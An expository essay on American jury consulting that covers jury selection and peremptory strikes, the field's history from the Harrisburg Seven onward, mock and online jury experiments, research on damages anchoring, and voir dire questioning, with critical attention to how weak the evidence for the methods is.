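# Jury consulting: why the law permits optimized courtroom persuasion, and what follows for AI

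## Jury trials, jury selection and the jury consultant's work

Jury consultants, most of whom call themselves trial consultants, help one side of a court case choose its jurors and fit its arguments to them. They survey the population of a court district, rehearse cases in front of paid audiences and advise lawyers on which prospective jurors to remove. Some also hire people to watch the trial and report on it every evening. The practice began in the United States in the early 1970s. It suits American courts because juries there decide many civil claims as well as criminal charges, and lawyers have a large say in who serves. Most cases never reach a jury, but Cleary points out in *Scientific Jury Selection* that predictions about what a jury would do influence whether the parties go to trial, so a consultant's advice can matter even in cases that settle.

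### From summons to verdict

Suppose a carpenter loses two fingers to a table saw and sues the manufacturer in federal court, claiming the saw needed a better guard. The case begins with discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and its witnesses answer questions under oath. If the two sides still cannot settle, the court needs a jury.

Jury selection starts with a random draw. Every federal court takes names from the state's voter lists. *Juror Selection Process*, from U.S. Courts, explains that courts add other lists, such as licensed drivers, where voters alone would not give a representative cross section of the community. The people drawn fill in a questionnaire about whether they qualify, and the court then summons a random selection of those who do, according to *Learn About Jury Service*, a guide from the federal courts. The people who come to the courthouse are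 called the venire. Up to this point, neither the carpenter nor the manufacturer has influenced who is in it.

That changes with voir dire, the questioning of prospective jurors before the jury is sworn. Practice varies a good deal between judges. In *Judge DeGuilio*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana describes one judge's civil trials. Lawyers may read the jurors' questionnaires from 2 p.m. the day before trial. The judge questions the jurors himself, then calls the lawyers to the bench to see whether they want him to ask anything else. Other judges let the lawyers do the questioning.

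Lawyers can remove a prospective juror in two ways. In a challenge for cause, a lawyer gives the judge a reason, such as that a woman's brother works for the saw company or that a man has said he would never award money for an injury. *A Look at the Trial Process*, from Miami County, Ohio, notes that each side may make any number of these challenges, but each one succeeds only if the judge accepts the reason. A peremptory challenge, or strike, needs no stated reason, though the law forbids strikes based on race or sex. Each side has a limited number of strikes. In a federal civil case, each party has three, under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Challenges* (2023). Rule 24 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which OpenJurist reproduces in *Title 18 USC Appendix VI*, sets the numbers for criminal cases.

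| Type of federal case | Strikes for the plaintiff or government | Strikes for the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | 3 | 3 |
| Misdemeanor | 3 | 3 |
| Felony (punishable by more than a year in prison) | 6 | 10 |
| Death penalty | 20 | 20 |

Judges can allow extra strikes, and in a civil case they can make several plaintiffs or several defendants share one set.

Judge DeGuilio seats eight jurors in a civil case. Each side has three peremptory strikes, so once the challenges for cause are over, fourteen people are enough to fill the seats, and the lawyers will remove six of them. In felony trials the strikes outnumber the seats. The same court's page *Judge Brady* describes a jury of twelve with two alternates, drawn from a venire of 35 to 40. The two sides have sixteen ordinary strikes between them and one more each for the alternates, which makes eighteen strikes for fourteen seats. The consultant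 Renato Stabile, whom the legal journalist Lat (2024) interviewed for *Why Jury Consultants Are Now Essential In High-Stakes Trials*, prefers the word "deselection", because lawyers can only remove people, and the other side will usually remove the jurors they favor.

The trial proper then follows the order in Warren County, Ohio's *The process of a jury trial*. Each side makes an opening statement, which previews its case but is not evidence. The carpenter's lawyers present their witnesses and exhibits, and the manufacturer's lawyers follow with theirs. After the closing arguments, the judge instructs the jury. According to the *Handbook for Trial Jurors* from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the judge determines the law and the jury decides the facts. So the judge will explain what makes a product defective and how sure the jurors must be, and the jurors will decide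 whether this saw was defective.

Jurors decide the case in a closed room, with no judge, lawyer or party present. In a federal civil case the verdict must be unanimous unless the parties have agreed otherwise, and the jury does not normally give reasons. This secrecy explains much of the consultant's work. A lawyer may try cases for thirty years and never watch a jury deliberate. The closest substitute a lawyer can buy is a mock deliberation, in which paid strangers argue about the case while observers watch through one-way glass.

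Lawyers call this arrangement the adversary system. Two partisan sides find the evidence, choose the witnesses and make the arguments, and each attacks the other's case through cross-examination. The judge stays neutral, enforces the rules and decides what the jury may hear. The jurors do not investigate. They must decide on the admitted evidence alone, so they are not supposed to consider an accident report that the judge has excluded or a news story they read at home. Jury selection is also partisan. The manufacturer and the carpenter each strike the people they fear most, and the hope is that those who remain don't lean strongly toward either side. That depends on the two sides being about equally good at judging whom to fear. A client who hires a jury consultant is trying to judge this better than the opponent does.

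### The Harrisburg Seven

Lawyers had always picked jurors by instinct and folklore. The defense lawyers in a 1972 federal trial in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, were the first to use a survey. Their clients were Philip Berrigan, a Catholic priest, and six other opponents of the Vietnam War, whom prosecutors accused of conspiring to destroy draft records and to kidnap Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser.

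Jay Schulman, a sociologist from Columbia University, ran the research with Richard Christie, Philip Shaver and others, none of whom charged a fee. They sympathized with the defendants and, as Cleary recounts, suspected that the government had chosen Harrisburg for its conservatism. Their polling suggested that eight in ten registered voters there held views unfavorable to the defense, so they aimed only for a fair jury. The team surveyed more than 1,000 residents, interviewed some of them again at greater length, and looked for background characteristics associated with sympathy or hostility. The resulting profile of a favorable juror was a female Democrat with no religious preference and a white-collar or skilled manual job. The defense lawyers used this profile and what they heard in voir dire to decide on their strikes.

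The jury could not agree on the conspiracy charges, with ten jurors for acquittal and two for conviction. The only guilty verdicts were for smuggling letters in and out of a prison. Because eight in ten of the town's voters had started out unsympathetic, the split looked like a major success for the method, and people in the field have cited the case as their founding success ever since.

The Harrisburg vote is weak evidence, though, because nobody picked a second jury without the survey and showed it the same trial. The polling measured what voters thought before they had heard any testimony, and the testimony was not strong. The government relied heavily on a paid informer, and the defense felt confident enough to rest without calling a witness, so an ordinary jury might also have declined to convict. The defendants also had excellent lawyers, among them Ramsey Clark, a former attorney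 general. Cleary raises the general problem that clients who get expert help with selection also tend to have better lawyers and more thorough preparation. The two jurors who held out for conviction had passed the same screening as the other ten. One such juror is enough to prevent an acquittal, so by the team's own standard the profile failed to identify the people it most needed to exclude.

Giewat (2008), a practicing jury consultant, reviewed *Scientific Jury Selection*, a book by the psychologists Joel Lieberman and Bruce Sales. Giewat accepts their conclusions that success stories of this kind lack a control group and that the evidence in a case affects the verdict more than the jurors' characteristics do.

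### From volunteers to an industry

For a few years the work stayed political. Schulman and Christie went on to help leaders of the American Indian Movement, whom the government prosecuted after the 1973 occupation of Wounded Knee, South Dakota. In MPR's *Jay Schulman and Richard Christie on Wounded Knee trial jury selection* (1974), a radio interview, they discussed the defense's survey of South Dakota and attributed the trial's move to St. Paul, Minnesota, to pervasive prejudice against Native Americans in South Dakota. Defense teams could thus also use surveys to persuade a judge to move a trial. John McConahay, a psychologist at Duke University, led a team that did this for Joan Little, a Black woman on trial in North Carolina for killing her jailer. The court moved the trial, the team drew up a juror profile, and the jury acquitted her after barely an hour.

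The customers were already changing. McConahay, Mullin and Frederick, in *The Trial of Joan Little*, mention social scientists who worked for defendants on the political right, such as John Mitchell and Maurice Stans, two members of Nixon's cabinet. They also name two permanent groups that took both civil and criminal cases, one of which was the National Jury Project. According to an abstract from NCJRS, the U.S. Justice Department's research library, the Harrisburg researchers founded the project in 1975, and the buyers of jury research after that were mostly law firms acting for very large companies, or for smaller opponents who thought they had a good case against one. In 1980 the telephone company MCI used scientific jury selection, which relies on surveys and statistics, in its antitrust suit against AT&T, and the jury awarded it $600 million. The verdict is no better evidence that the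 method works than Harrisburg was, but the fee looked small compared with the award.

Consultants founded the American Society of Trial Consultants in 1982, and the trade grew quickly during the 1980s by borrowing focus groups and consumer profiling from market research. An estimate that Cleary cites from the researcher Franklin Strier put the trade at $400 million a year by 1999, with more than 400 firms and 700 practitioners. Strier found it ironic that a method volunteers had devised for penniless radicals had become a service chiefly for wealthy litigants. The most common complaint about jury consulting is still that this is unfair.

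Both sides in large civil suits now usually hire a jury consultant. The trial lawyer Orin Snyder told Lat that he had not gone to trial without one in fifteen years. Most of the people Lat interviewed sell the service or buy it regularly, so their enthusiasm is unsurprising. At least one prominent trial lawyer, Alex Spiro, does not use a consultant. Government agencies also buy these services. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission invited bids for mock-jury and jury-consulting services for its enforcement division, in a notice HigherGov lists as *Mock Jury Services* (2025). The contract would run for ten years if every option were exercised.

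### What a client buys, and when

The carpenter probably could not afford the full service, but the manufacturer could, especially if it faced hundreds of similar claims. The law firm Perkins Coie sets out the usual sequence of steps in its *Litigation Consulting Plan*.

1. During discovery, the consultant runs focus groups on parts of the case and prepares witnesses for their depositions, the sworn interviews that take place before trial. A survey of the district's residents may come at this stage as well.
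2. Some two to three months before trial, a mock jury hears a shortened version of both sides' cases and deliberates. The lawyers revise their strategy in the light of what they saw. Clients with enough money repeat the exercise.
3. In the last six weeks, the consultant drafts a juror questionnaire for the court to approve, a profile of high-risk jurors and questions for voir dire. The witnesses and the opening statement get their rehearsals.
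4. On the first day of trial, the consultant sits in court and advises on strikes, often with colleagues elsewhere searching the public records and social media of the people in the venire.
5. While the trial runs, a shadow jury may follow it and report its reactions. Proskauer, another law firm, recommends this only "when the case warrants the cost" and suggests a cheaper substitute, which is the consultant's own daily impressions.
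6. After the verdict, where the court's rules permit, the consultant interviews the real jurors.

Jury selection gave the field its name, but Giewat thinks lawyers get more for their money from pretrial research, which tests themes, exposes weaknesses and helps a client decide whether to settle.

Lat reports that jury consultants charge tens of thousands of dollars for a limited exercise of a few days, and millions when a firm joins early, helps shape the strategy and stays through a trial lasting months. *What Does a Mock Trial Cost?* (National Law Review, 2022), written by a consulting firm, reports quotes of $10,000 to $60,000, and sometimes more, for a mock trial alone. The price depends mainly on the city, the number of days and the number of mock jurors, with three panels needing about thirty people. Some firms leave the cost of rooms and recruitment out of their quotes, which can nearly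 double the bill.

### A profession without a license

No state requires jury consultants to have a license, and practitioners come from psychology, law, marketing, communications and theater. Their methods also differ. Stabile told Lat that his firm follows the data even when they are counterintuitive, while Robert Hirschhorn, who has picked juries for forty years, called his own approach perhaps 20 or 30 percent science and the rest instinct. Some critics want licensing for this reason, but Giewat objects that consultants, unlike lawyers or psychologists, have no common training on which to base a license.

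What exists instead is a voluntary code, which the American Society of Trial Consultants (2025) last revised in May 2025. Only the parts headed "Professional Standards" are enforceable, and only by the society. Under those standards a consultant may not:

- publish a win-loss record;
- deliberately contact seated jurors or people summoned for jury duty, unless the court permits it;
- use deception to get information that would otherwise be out of reach;
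- recommend strikes based on race, gender or any other ground that local law forbids;
- knowingly let a client put more confidence in mock-jury results than the research justifies.

Consultants must also urge witnesses to tell the truth. Only the society's practice guidelines, which it does not enforce, include the more specific rule against scripting a witness's answers and the advice to warn clients that small-group research is a limited guide to a case's outcome. Strier called an earlier version of the code "anemic". The society also has no power over consultants who are not members.

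Lawyers exert the firmer control over consultants. A consultant whom a lawyer retains works under that lawyer's direction, and the guidelines leave final responsibility for every strike with the lawyer, who, unlike the consultant, has a license to lose. Clients have a practical reason to accept this arrangement, because material prepared for litigation under a lawyer's direction generally counts as work product, which opponents can obtain only in limited circumstances. If a litigant hires the consultant directly, the code requires the consultant to warn that the research probably lacks this protection, so the other side might get to read it.

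## Testing a case on mock juries

A lawyer cannot try an argument on the jurors who will decide the case, and cannot learn much from earlier juries either, because they deliberate in secret. In 1955, however, the Chicago Jury Project, a University of Chicago program with money from the Ford Foundation, made audio recordings of several juries deliberating in a federal court. According to *Jury Decision Making* (2001), a review of 45 years of research by Devine, Clayton and colleagues, the recordings drew strong protest, and the federal government and most states banned access to the jury room.

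The Chicago researchers studied deliberations indirectly. They interviewed jurors after 225 trials and reconstructed the first vote in each. The side with the majority on that vote won more than 90 percent of the time. They also played recordings of an invented trial to people on jury duty, who then deliberated as mock juries. Researchers in Arizona later got rare access to the deliberations of real civil juries, but *Mock juries, real trials* (Ross, 2024) still calls live criminal deliberation all but impossible to study.

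Litigants test their arguments on people who stand in for the real jurors. They have good reason not to rely on their lawyers' forecasts. *Crowd sourcing and data analytics* (Chao, Robertson and Yokum, 2018) cites a survey in which 481 litigators each named a minimum goal for a pending case and estimated the chance of reaching it. The median estimate was 70 percent, but only 56 percent of the litigators reached their goal.

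### From a focus group to an online experiment

The cheapest test is a focus group. In the carpenter's suit over the table saw, the manufacturer's consultant might pay ten local residents for an evening. A moderator describes the accident in a few neutral sentences and asks what else they would want to know. Someone may ask whether the carpenter had taken the guard off himself, and someone else whether other saws stop when they touch skin. The moderator then adds facts a few at a time and listens for changes in the group's views. The group doesn't need to reach a verdict. The lawyers get a list of its questions and assumptions while discovery is still open, so they can look for the answers.

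A mock trial comes later and takes two to four days in a large case. A recruiting firm finds perhaps 24 or 36 residents who qualify for jury service and roughly match the district's population. The recruits promise confidentiality and fill in a questionnaire about their backgrounds and opinions. One of the manufacturer's own lawyers plays the carpenter's lawyer and has to argue well, because the client learns little from beating a weak opponent. Each side presents a condensed case that mixes argument with exhibits and video of the witnesses' depositions. After each presentation, the mock jurors write down which side they favor, which helps the consultant see when opinions changed. Someone playing the judge then reads the legal instructions. The consultant splits the group into two or three juries, which deliberate in separate rooms while the lawyers watch. Each jury fills in a verdict form,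 and a moderator asks its members about their reasons. Longer exercises leave time for live witnesses or for a revised presentation to a new group.

Online experiments leave out the discussion so that many more people can take part. *The Case for Scientific Jury Experiments*, by Chao, Robertson and Yokum, describes the procedure.

1. The lawyers record a short version of both sides' cases, often about 15 minutes a side, or write one if the stakes are small. A narrator reads the judge's instructions.
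2. They prepare at least two versions that differ in one respect. In one, the manufacturer might only deny that the saw was defective. In the other it would also suggest a figure for damages in case the jury disagrees. Testing two wordings of an instruction at the same time makes four versions. The three researchers have generally stopped at three such differences.
3. They recruit mock jurors from a crowdsourcing platform, where people do short tasks for pay. They recommend more than a hundred for each version.
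4. Software assigns each person to a version at random, so that the groups should be alike on average in everything except the version they saw.
5. Each mock juror decides alone whether the defendant is liable and, if so, for how much. Nobody knows what the experiment is testing, so nobody can try to please the researcher.
6. An analyst compares the verdicts and awards between versions and checks whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

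A study can take less than a week. The trial lawyer Brent Walker, interviewed for *Big Data, Big Impact* (Casady, 2025), said that a small study costs about $7,000 and one with 2,000 or more people costs $20,000 to $25,000. The price of the larger study is within the range consulting firms quote for a mock trial with thirty people.

The best-known version of the method takes its name from *JuryBall*, a 2024 book by the trial lawyers Alicia Campbell, John Campbell and Sean Claggett. According to Insurance Journal's *The Big Data/AI ‘Revolution’ Is Driving Up Verdicts, Settlements* (2026), they advise testing variations of a case on new groups of mock jurors until the strongest version emerges. Each mock juror costs less than $60 for about an hour. The three lawyers also give advice on screening out people who sign up for such work repeatedly or live outside the United States, and suggest that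 every case worth more than $500,000 will soon need this kind of research. Some lawyers now also try arguments on language models prompted to answer as jurors would.

An experiment can compare only the versions that somebody thought to write. The manufacturer won't learn from it that jurors are wondering about the missing guard unless the researchers also ask for comments and read them. Randy Sorrels, a Texas lawyer who uses the large studies, told Casady that he still runs focus groups and mock trials too, which seems sensible for a client who can pay for all three.

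### Why asking jurors what moved them does not work

At the end of a mock trial, the moderator usually asks the participants what persuaded them. Chao and his coauthors think the answers are close to worthless, because people often don't know. Their best evidence is an experiment in *The Inability to Self-Diagnose Bias* (Yokum, Robertson and Palmer, 2019).

In a study of about 1,000 mock jurors, half read an article that portrayed a doctor very negatively, using facts that a court would not have admitted as evidence. The other half read something irrelevant. The researchers asked everyone, in words from Supreme Court guidance, whether they could be impartial. The jurors then watched a 32-minute video of a malpractice trial against the doctor, with opening statements, two experts under cross-examination, closing arguments and instructions. Each decided whether the doctor had been negligent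 and, if so, how much the patient should get for pain and suffering.

Nine in ten of those who had read the hostile article said it would not affect their verdict, but they were more than twice as likely as the others to find for the patient. The answers also couldn't be used to tell which people were more biased. Robertson, Yokum and Palmer report in *The Inability of Jurors to Self-Diagnose Bias*, a summary of the work, that people admitted bias equally often whichever article they had read, and that those who admitted it were no more likely to find the doctor liable. The effect on awards remained after the people who admitted bias were removed from the data.

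The experiment tested only bias from news coverage, and Robertson and colleagues concede that real jurors in a courthouse may judge their own bias more accurately, or may be even more eager to sound fair. Even so, it is a strong argument for random assignment, because a moderator who had asked these people about the article would have reported that it did no harm.

In group discussions, people tend to agree with each other and with whoever seems to be in charge, so one confident participant can make a minor point look decisive. Watching this still has some value, because a real jury may also include a confident person.

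### How many mock jurors are enough

Suppose 24 people hear the saw case and 16 of them, or 67 percent, favor the manufacturer. A different 24 people might have split differently. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95 percent confidence interval. If they drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true share. For 16 out of 24, the interval runs from about 45 to 84 percent. Because that range extends below 50 percent, the manufacturer can't tell whether most people in the district favor its side.

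The example comes from Chao and colleagues, who misprint the count as 18, though their percentage and interval fit 16. With 18 out of 24, the interval would be about 53 to 90 percent and the manufacturer could be fairly confident of majority support, so a difference of two people is enough to change the advice a client gets.

For larger samples, if a share *p* of *n* mock jurors favor one side, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin is 3.1 percentage points either way. Because of the square root, doubling the sample to 2,000 only reduces it to 2.2 points. The formula assumes that people decide independently. Once 24 mock jurors have deliberated in two groups of twelve, their final votes are closer to two observations than to 24, so consultants collect individual opinions before deliberation starts.

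Clients who are weighing a settlement want a dollar estimate of what the case is worth. In an example from Chao and colleagues, 324 of 800 mock jurors (40.5 percent) find the defendant liable, and those 324 award $1.42 million on average. Multiplying the average award by 40.5 percent gives an expected value of $575,100. If the plaintiff trusted this figure and did not mind risk, he should accept any offer above it, or somewhat less to avoid the cost of a trial.

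That figure is much less exact than it looks. Damages vary far more than votes do, because a few people award enormous sums. In the same example, the 95 percent interval for the average award runs from $450,000 to $3.7 million. Even if the 40.5 percent were exactly right, the case could be worth from about $180,000 to $1.5 million.

The calculation also treats the share of individuals who find liability as the chance that a jury will, but the two differ. If 40.5 percent of the population would side with the carpenter, a jury of twelve drawn at random starts with a majority for him about 17 percent of the time and with an even split about 18 percent of the time. If the first majority always prevailed and even splits went each way half the time, he would win about 26 percent of trials, and with the same average award his case would be worth around $366,000. Real juries don't always follow this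 pattern, and some cannot agree at all. But where majorities usually win, the less popular side's chance of winning is lower than its share of mock jurors.

Large samples can also help a manufacturer that faces hundreds of similar claims. Federal judges often try a few such cases first to show both sides what the rest are worth, but a dozen of these trials involve at most 144 jurors. An online experiment can vary the plaintiff, for example with a professional carpenter in one version and a hobbyist in another, to give the manufacturer a separate estimate for each kind of claim.

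### What happens when the plaintiff asks for more

The most thoroughly tested question in this field is how much money a plaintiff should request. Medical bills and lost wages are documented, but jurors have little to guide them in valuing pain and suffering. Their estimates therefore tend to move toward a number they have just heard, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Lawyers used to worry that an outrageous request would lose them the jury's trust and perhaps the whole case.

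In 2016 John Campbell and the three researchers behind the online method published a test of both ideas. Mock jurors saw a shortened malpractice trial in which the patient's lawyer asked for either $250,000 or $5 million for pain and suffering. The defense either said that any award should be no more than $50,000, ignored the request, or attacked it as outrageous, which made six versions of the trial. To get closer to real verdicts, the researchers combined each juror's decision with those of eleven others picked at random.

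The higher request raised awards sharply. It also made mock jurors slightly less likely to find the doctor liable, so the old worry was partly justified, but this effect was small compared with the increase in awards. None of the three replies did much to counter the $5 million request. Many defense lawyers avoid naming a figure because they fear it will sound like an admission of liability, but suggesting $50,000 did not make mock jurors more likely to find the doctor liable.

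Campbell, Chao and Robertson (2017), in *Time Is Money*, followed this up by showing a trial video of about 40 minutes to 732 people from Amazon's crowdsourcing site, who were paid four dollars each. The researchers excluded anyone who had seen the video in an earlier study, had poor ratings from past tasks, or finished faster than the video could play. In the case, a doctor had sent a man with back pain home with over-the-counter medicine, although a national guideline called for a scan. The man was now permanently disabled and had about nine and a half years to live.

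Only the end of the closing argument for the patient varied. The lawyer asked for $5 million, pointed out that the patient would spend 4,979,520 minutes in pain, did both, or did neither.

| Closing argument | Mock jurors | Found the doctor liable | Average award, if liable | Average over all mock jurors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 184 | 51.1% | $473,489 | $241,891 |
| Minutes of pain only | 173 | 56.6% | $714,317 | $404,642 |
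| $5 million only | 185 | 50.8% | $1,887,500 | $959,054 |
| Both | 190 | 61.1% | $2,042,006 | $1,246,698 |

Asking for $5 million without mentioning the minutes quadrupled the average award but did not change the share who found the doctor liable. Including the minutes did not reliably raise awards, but it unexpectedly affected liability. Across the two versions with the minutes, 59 percent found the doctor liable, against 51 percent in the other two. This makes no legal sense, because how long a man suffers has no bearing on whether his doctor was careless. The statistical evidence for this effect is only moderately strong, and a repeat with 179 law students showed a difference in the same direction that could easily have been chance. I am much surer that the $5 million request raised awards than that the minutes affected liability.

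Neither experiment can show which award was right. Campbell and colleagues suspect that people who never deal in millions may set too low a figure when nobody suggests one. Jurisdictions disagree about whether lawyers may do so. By the researchers' count, 24 let lawyers both name a sum and break it down by time, four states allow neither, and the rest fall in between or leave it to the judge.

In *Requesting Less, Winning More*, Shaw and Larson (2026) describe plaintiffs who withdraw their claim for medical expenses just so that the jury will not hear a small number. The judge then rules the bills irrelevant, and nobody may mention them. Shaw and Larson report that these plaintiffs often win large awards. This fits the theory that hearing a small number leads jurors to award less, but it does not show what the plaintiffs would have won with the bills in evidence.

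Real juries seem harder to sway. Seidman Diamond, Murphy and colleagues (2011), in *Damage Anchors on Real Juries*, studied actual deliberations and found that jurors often dismissed requests for pain and suffering as irrelevant or outrageous. Requests backed by firmer evidence had more influence. They concluded that extreme requests may do little undue harm. The two lines of research don't flatly contradict each other. In real trials, lawyers ask for more when injuries are worse, so observation alone can't isolate the effect of the request, and a juror who scoffs at $5 million might still have awarded less without hearing that figure. But the mock jurors sat alone in front of a screen, with no other jurors to dismiss the number, so the fourfold increase is probably an upper estimate of what a lawyer could get from a real jury.

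### Do mock verdicts predict real ones?

Nobody has shown that mock juries predict real verdicts with any precision. Chao and colleagues, who sell mock jury research through a firm called Hugo Analytics, acknowledge that the field still needs studies comparing mock juries with real juries in real trials. Academic work has the same gap. Of the 206 studies of deliberating juries that Devine and colleagues found, 136 used mock juries, which typically had 30 minutes to reach a verdict.

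Mock jurors differ from real jurors. The 732 people in the 2017 experiment were younger, better educated and more liberal than the country as a whole, and 60 percent leaned Democratic. The trial is also different, because lawyers cut a two-week case to half an hour and choose what to keep, so they may leave out a tedious expert or an evasive witness. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases*, a chapter in a handbook on the economics of injury law, cites the lack of cross-examination as one weakness of such experiments. Mock jurors also know that their answers won't reduce what an injured person receives.

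Deliberation is the hardest thing to replace. *Trust (but Guide) Your Jurors on Damages*, published on JD Supra, describes research in which groups moved further in whatever direction their majority already favored, so their awards were more extreme than the individual answers would predict. A larger sample of individuals does not fix this. In its defense, Campbell's team cites earlier work in which the median of the jurors' individual awards was the best single predictor of the jury's final figure. Both findings can be true, since the best available predictor may still be a poor one. The live mock trial has very few participants, but it is the only one of the three methods in which anyone argues toward a verdict.

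These weaknesses affect forecasts more than comparisons. If an online sample is too generous to plaintiffs, it will be too generous in both versions of the saw case, so the difference between them may still be accurate. A consultant therefore has better grounds for saying that suggesting a figure lowers the award than for saying that the case is worth $575,100. The comparison can still be wrong if the argument works differently on the kinds of people missing from the sample.

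Clients mostly hear success stories. Walker told Casady that one jury awarded exactly what his study had shown. At a jury science conference in Madrid, he said such data had influenced his last four eight-figure verdicts. Ramirez (2026), in *How Sean Claggett Uses Big Data*, a post on a software vendor's site, describes a Utah wrongful-death case in which Claggett's data put the top of the realistic range at around $78 million. The jury awarded $81 million, which Ramirez presents as precision even though it fell outside the range. In the best-known example from *JuryBall*, a victim of child sexual abuse in New Mexico turned down a $15 million offer after online tests suggested that even a bad result at trial would bring at least $77 million. The jury awarded $485 million. The offer may well have been too low, as the research suggested, but the forecast's accuracy can't be judged, because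 any award above $77 million would have counted as a success.

Lawyers and consultants choose which of these cases to publish, and a firm has no reason to publicize a forecast that missed by a factor of ten. A fair test would be easy to design. Consultants would deposit each forecast, with its range, with a third party before trial, and someone would later count how many verdicts fell inside the ranges, including defense wins. John Campbell, who sells such studies through a firm called Empirical Jury, admits that they don't predict verdicts to the dollar. Sorrels says they have "usually" proved correct in his experience. Neither man says how many forecasts he is basing this on.

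### Are large mock juries driving up awards?

Insurers, who pay many of the awards in injury cases, think mock-jury testing raises them. In September 2026 an insurance executive and several defense lawyers told Insurance Journal that plaintiffs' firms were using online mock juries of up to 1,200 people, along with other data tools, to push verdicts and settlements ever higher. This is plausible. Campbell told Casady that mostly plaintiffs' lawyers use these studies and that the defense has been slow to adopt them, and the anchoring experiments show at least one way testing could raise awards.

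But the evidence for this claim is thin. Awards of $10 million or more rose 41 percent from 2024 to 2025, according to Marathon Strategies, a communications firm, but much else was changing too. The same defense lawyers also blame outside investors who pay for lawsuits in return for a share of the winnings, a business now worth more than $16 billion a year. An earlier Marathon report, which the ABA Journal covered in *2024 produced record number of 'thermonuclear verdicts,' report finds*, suggested that younger jurors trust corporations less. Marathon's list of huge verdicts, compiled from court records, media reports and commercial databases, also leaves out plaintiffs who tested their cases and lost. Greg Katz, a managing partner at a large insurance defense firm and one of the method's sharpest critics, conceded that it had not changed litigation completely.

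The research can also raise the average verdict by changing which cases go to trial. The New Mexico plaintiff might have settled for $15 million, and then there would have been no verdict. If testing leads plaintiffs with strong cases to refuse low offers, more strong cases will reach juries and the average award will rise, even if the arguments are no more persuasive than before.

Separating these explanations would require records of all comparable cases, including settlements and defense wins, and of which plaintiffs had bought a study. Researchers could start by comparing the same law firms before and after they adopted the method, against firms that never did. A better test would be for a firm with many similar cases to pay for studies in a randomly chosen half of them. Insurers hold much of the settlement data and could publish it. Until somebody does this work, the claim is a guess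 by people with an interest in limiting awards, much as the success stories come from people with an interest in selling studies.

### What the law requires

A litigant can hire a mock jury without getting permission or telling the court, and the mock jury's verdict is not binding. The rules that matter concern secrecy and the real jurors.

Mock jurors hear a client's strategy and often see documents that are not public, so consultants make them sign confidentiality agreements and collect the materials afterwards. Leaks are harder to prevent online, where anyone can photograph a screen, and the risk of a leak is one reason to change the parties' names. If a judge has ordered the parties to keep certain documents confidential, the lawyers must leave them out or make sure the order allows mock jurors to see them.

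The consultant must also keep out of the sample anyone who may be called for the real jury. Someone who had heard the manufacturer's rehearsal, perhaps including evidence the judge later excluded, could not fairly judge the carpenter's case. Showing the rehearsal to someone who already had a summons could also look like an attempt to influence a juror. Recruiters ask about summonses and turn away anyone who has one. In a small county they may recruit from a similar county nearby, and an online study can leave out the trial district. Each precaution makes the sample a little less like the venire. Chao and colleagues would like courts to let people sitting idle in the jury waiting room act as mock jurors for other parties' settlement talks. These people would be a far better match than those recruited through a crowdsourcing site.

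## Questioning prospective jurors

A mock jury shows the carpenter's lawyers how people like the prospective jurors react to his case. In voir dire, the lawyers question the prospective jurors themselves, usually under a time limit. Judges let the lawyers ask what people believe, so that they know whom to challenge or strike, but try to stop them from using the questions to start arguing the case. Judges can't separate the two completely, because prospective jurors learn something about a case from any question about it.

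### Asking about attitudes

The last question in *General Voir Dire Questions* (2022), Judge S. Kate Vaughan's list for civil trials in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, is whether anyone can think of a reason they could not reach a fair and impartial verdict. The lawyers then get a set number of minutes for their own questions. Robertson and colleagues note that lawyers sometimes call the question about fairness "the magic question", since a juror who promises to be fair will generally stay. A prospective juror who dislikes lawsuits has little reason to speak up. She would have to call herself unfair in front of a judge and thirty strangers, and she may sincerely believe she is fair, like the mock jurors who said a hostile article about a doctor would not affect them.

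Jury consultants prefer to ask about attitudes and experiences and to draw their own conclusions. In a written questionnaire for the saw case, they might include these items:

- "People who get hurt are too quick to sue." (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree)
- "If a product meets government safety standards, its maker has done enough." (same scale)
- "Have you or anyone close to you ever removed a guard from a power tool? Please tell us what happened."
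- "What was your first thought when you heard that this case involves a table saw?"

Scaled items let people express a mild opinion without admitting to a bias, and they let lawyers compare answers across all the prospective jurors. A good questionnaire includes some statements that favor the plaintiff and some that favor the defendant, because some people agree with almost anything they read. Open questions take longer to answer and are harder to compare, but they bring up things the lawyers didn't think to ask about. For example, a man might write that his father lost a thumb to a saw and never blamed anyone.

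The judge decides whether to use a questionnaire. The Maryland Judiciary's *Expanded Voir Dire Pilot* (2025), a guide for judges and lawyers, suggests that the two sides try to agree on a draft and that prospective jurors usually fill it in on the day of selection, though the court can mail it earlier in long or highly publicized cases. Jurors confirm under oath that their answers are true, the judge follows up on sensitive ones in private, and the court collects every copy at the end. According to the guide, people may disclose more on paper than aloud. A written answer also lets the carpenter's side learn that a man thinks all injury lawyers are crooks without the other prospective jurors hearing him say it.

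The wording of spoken questions matters too. In *Are Judges Making It Harder or Easier for Jurors to Admit Bias*, a consultant at the law firm Holland & Hart approves of judges who attribute bias to a past experience instead of to the juror's character. The consultant would go further and ask whether either side starts "a few steps behind the other", and objects most to judges who suggest that bias is unlikely, since this makes anyone who admits to it seem unusual.

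### Does longer questioning work better?

The best evidence comes from three online experiments with a total of 2,041 paid participants, reported in *The Impact of Minimal Versus Extended Voir Dire and Judicial Rehabilitation* (Salerno, Campbell and colleagues, 2021). Each experiment used a different civil case: an insurer accused of bad faith, a doctor who missed a diagnosis, and a claim for wrongful birth, in which parents say that medical negligence deprived them of the chance to avoid or end a pregnancy.

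The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group got no questions before the case. Another got minimal voir dire, with questions about their previous legal experience and whether they considered themselves biased. The third got extended voir dire, with specific questions about lawsuits, the kinds of parties involved and the relevant law. Everyone then read the case, gave a verdict and said how biased they thought they had been.

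Answers to the minimal questions did not predict verdicts or awards, and neither did demographic information. Most of the extended questions predicted both. Holland & Hart's *Treat Truncated Voir Dire as Useless* gives figures from a 2020 draft of the study:

| Type of questioning | Variation in verdicts explained | Variation in damages explained |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0.6% | 2% |
| Extended | 20% | 19% |

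For damages, 19 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between the awards predicted from the answers and the actual awards, while 2 percent corresponds to about 0.14. A lawyer with the extended answers would still misjudge many individuals, but would do much better than one who knew only that everyone had promised to be fair.

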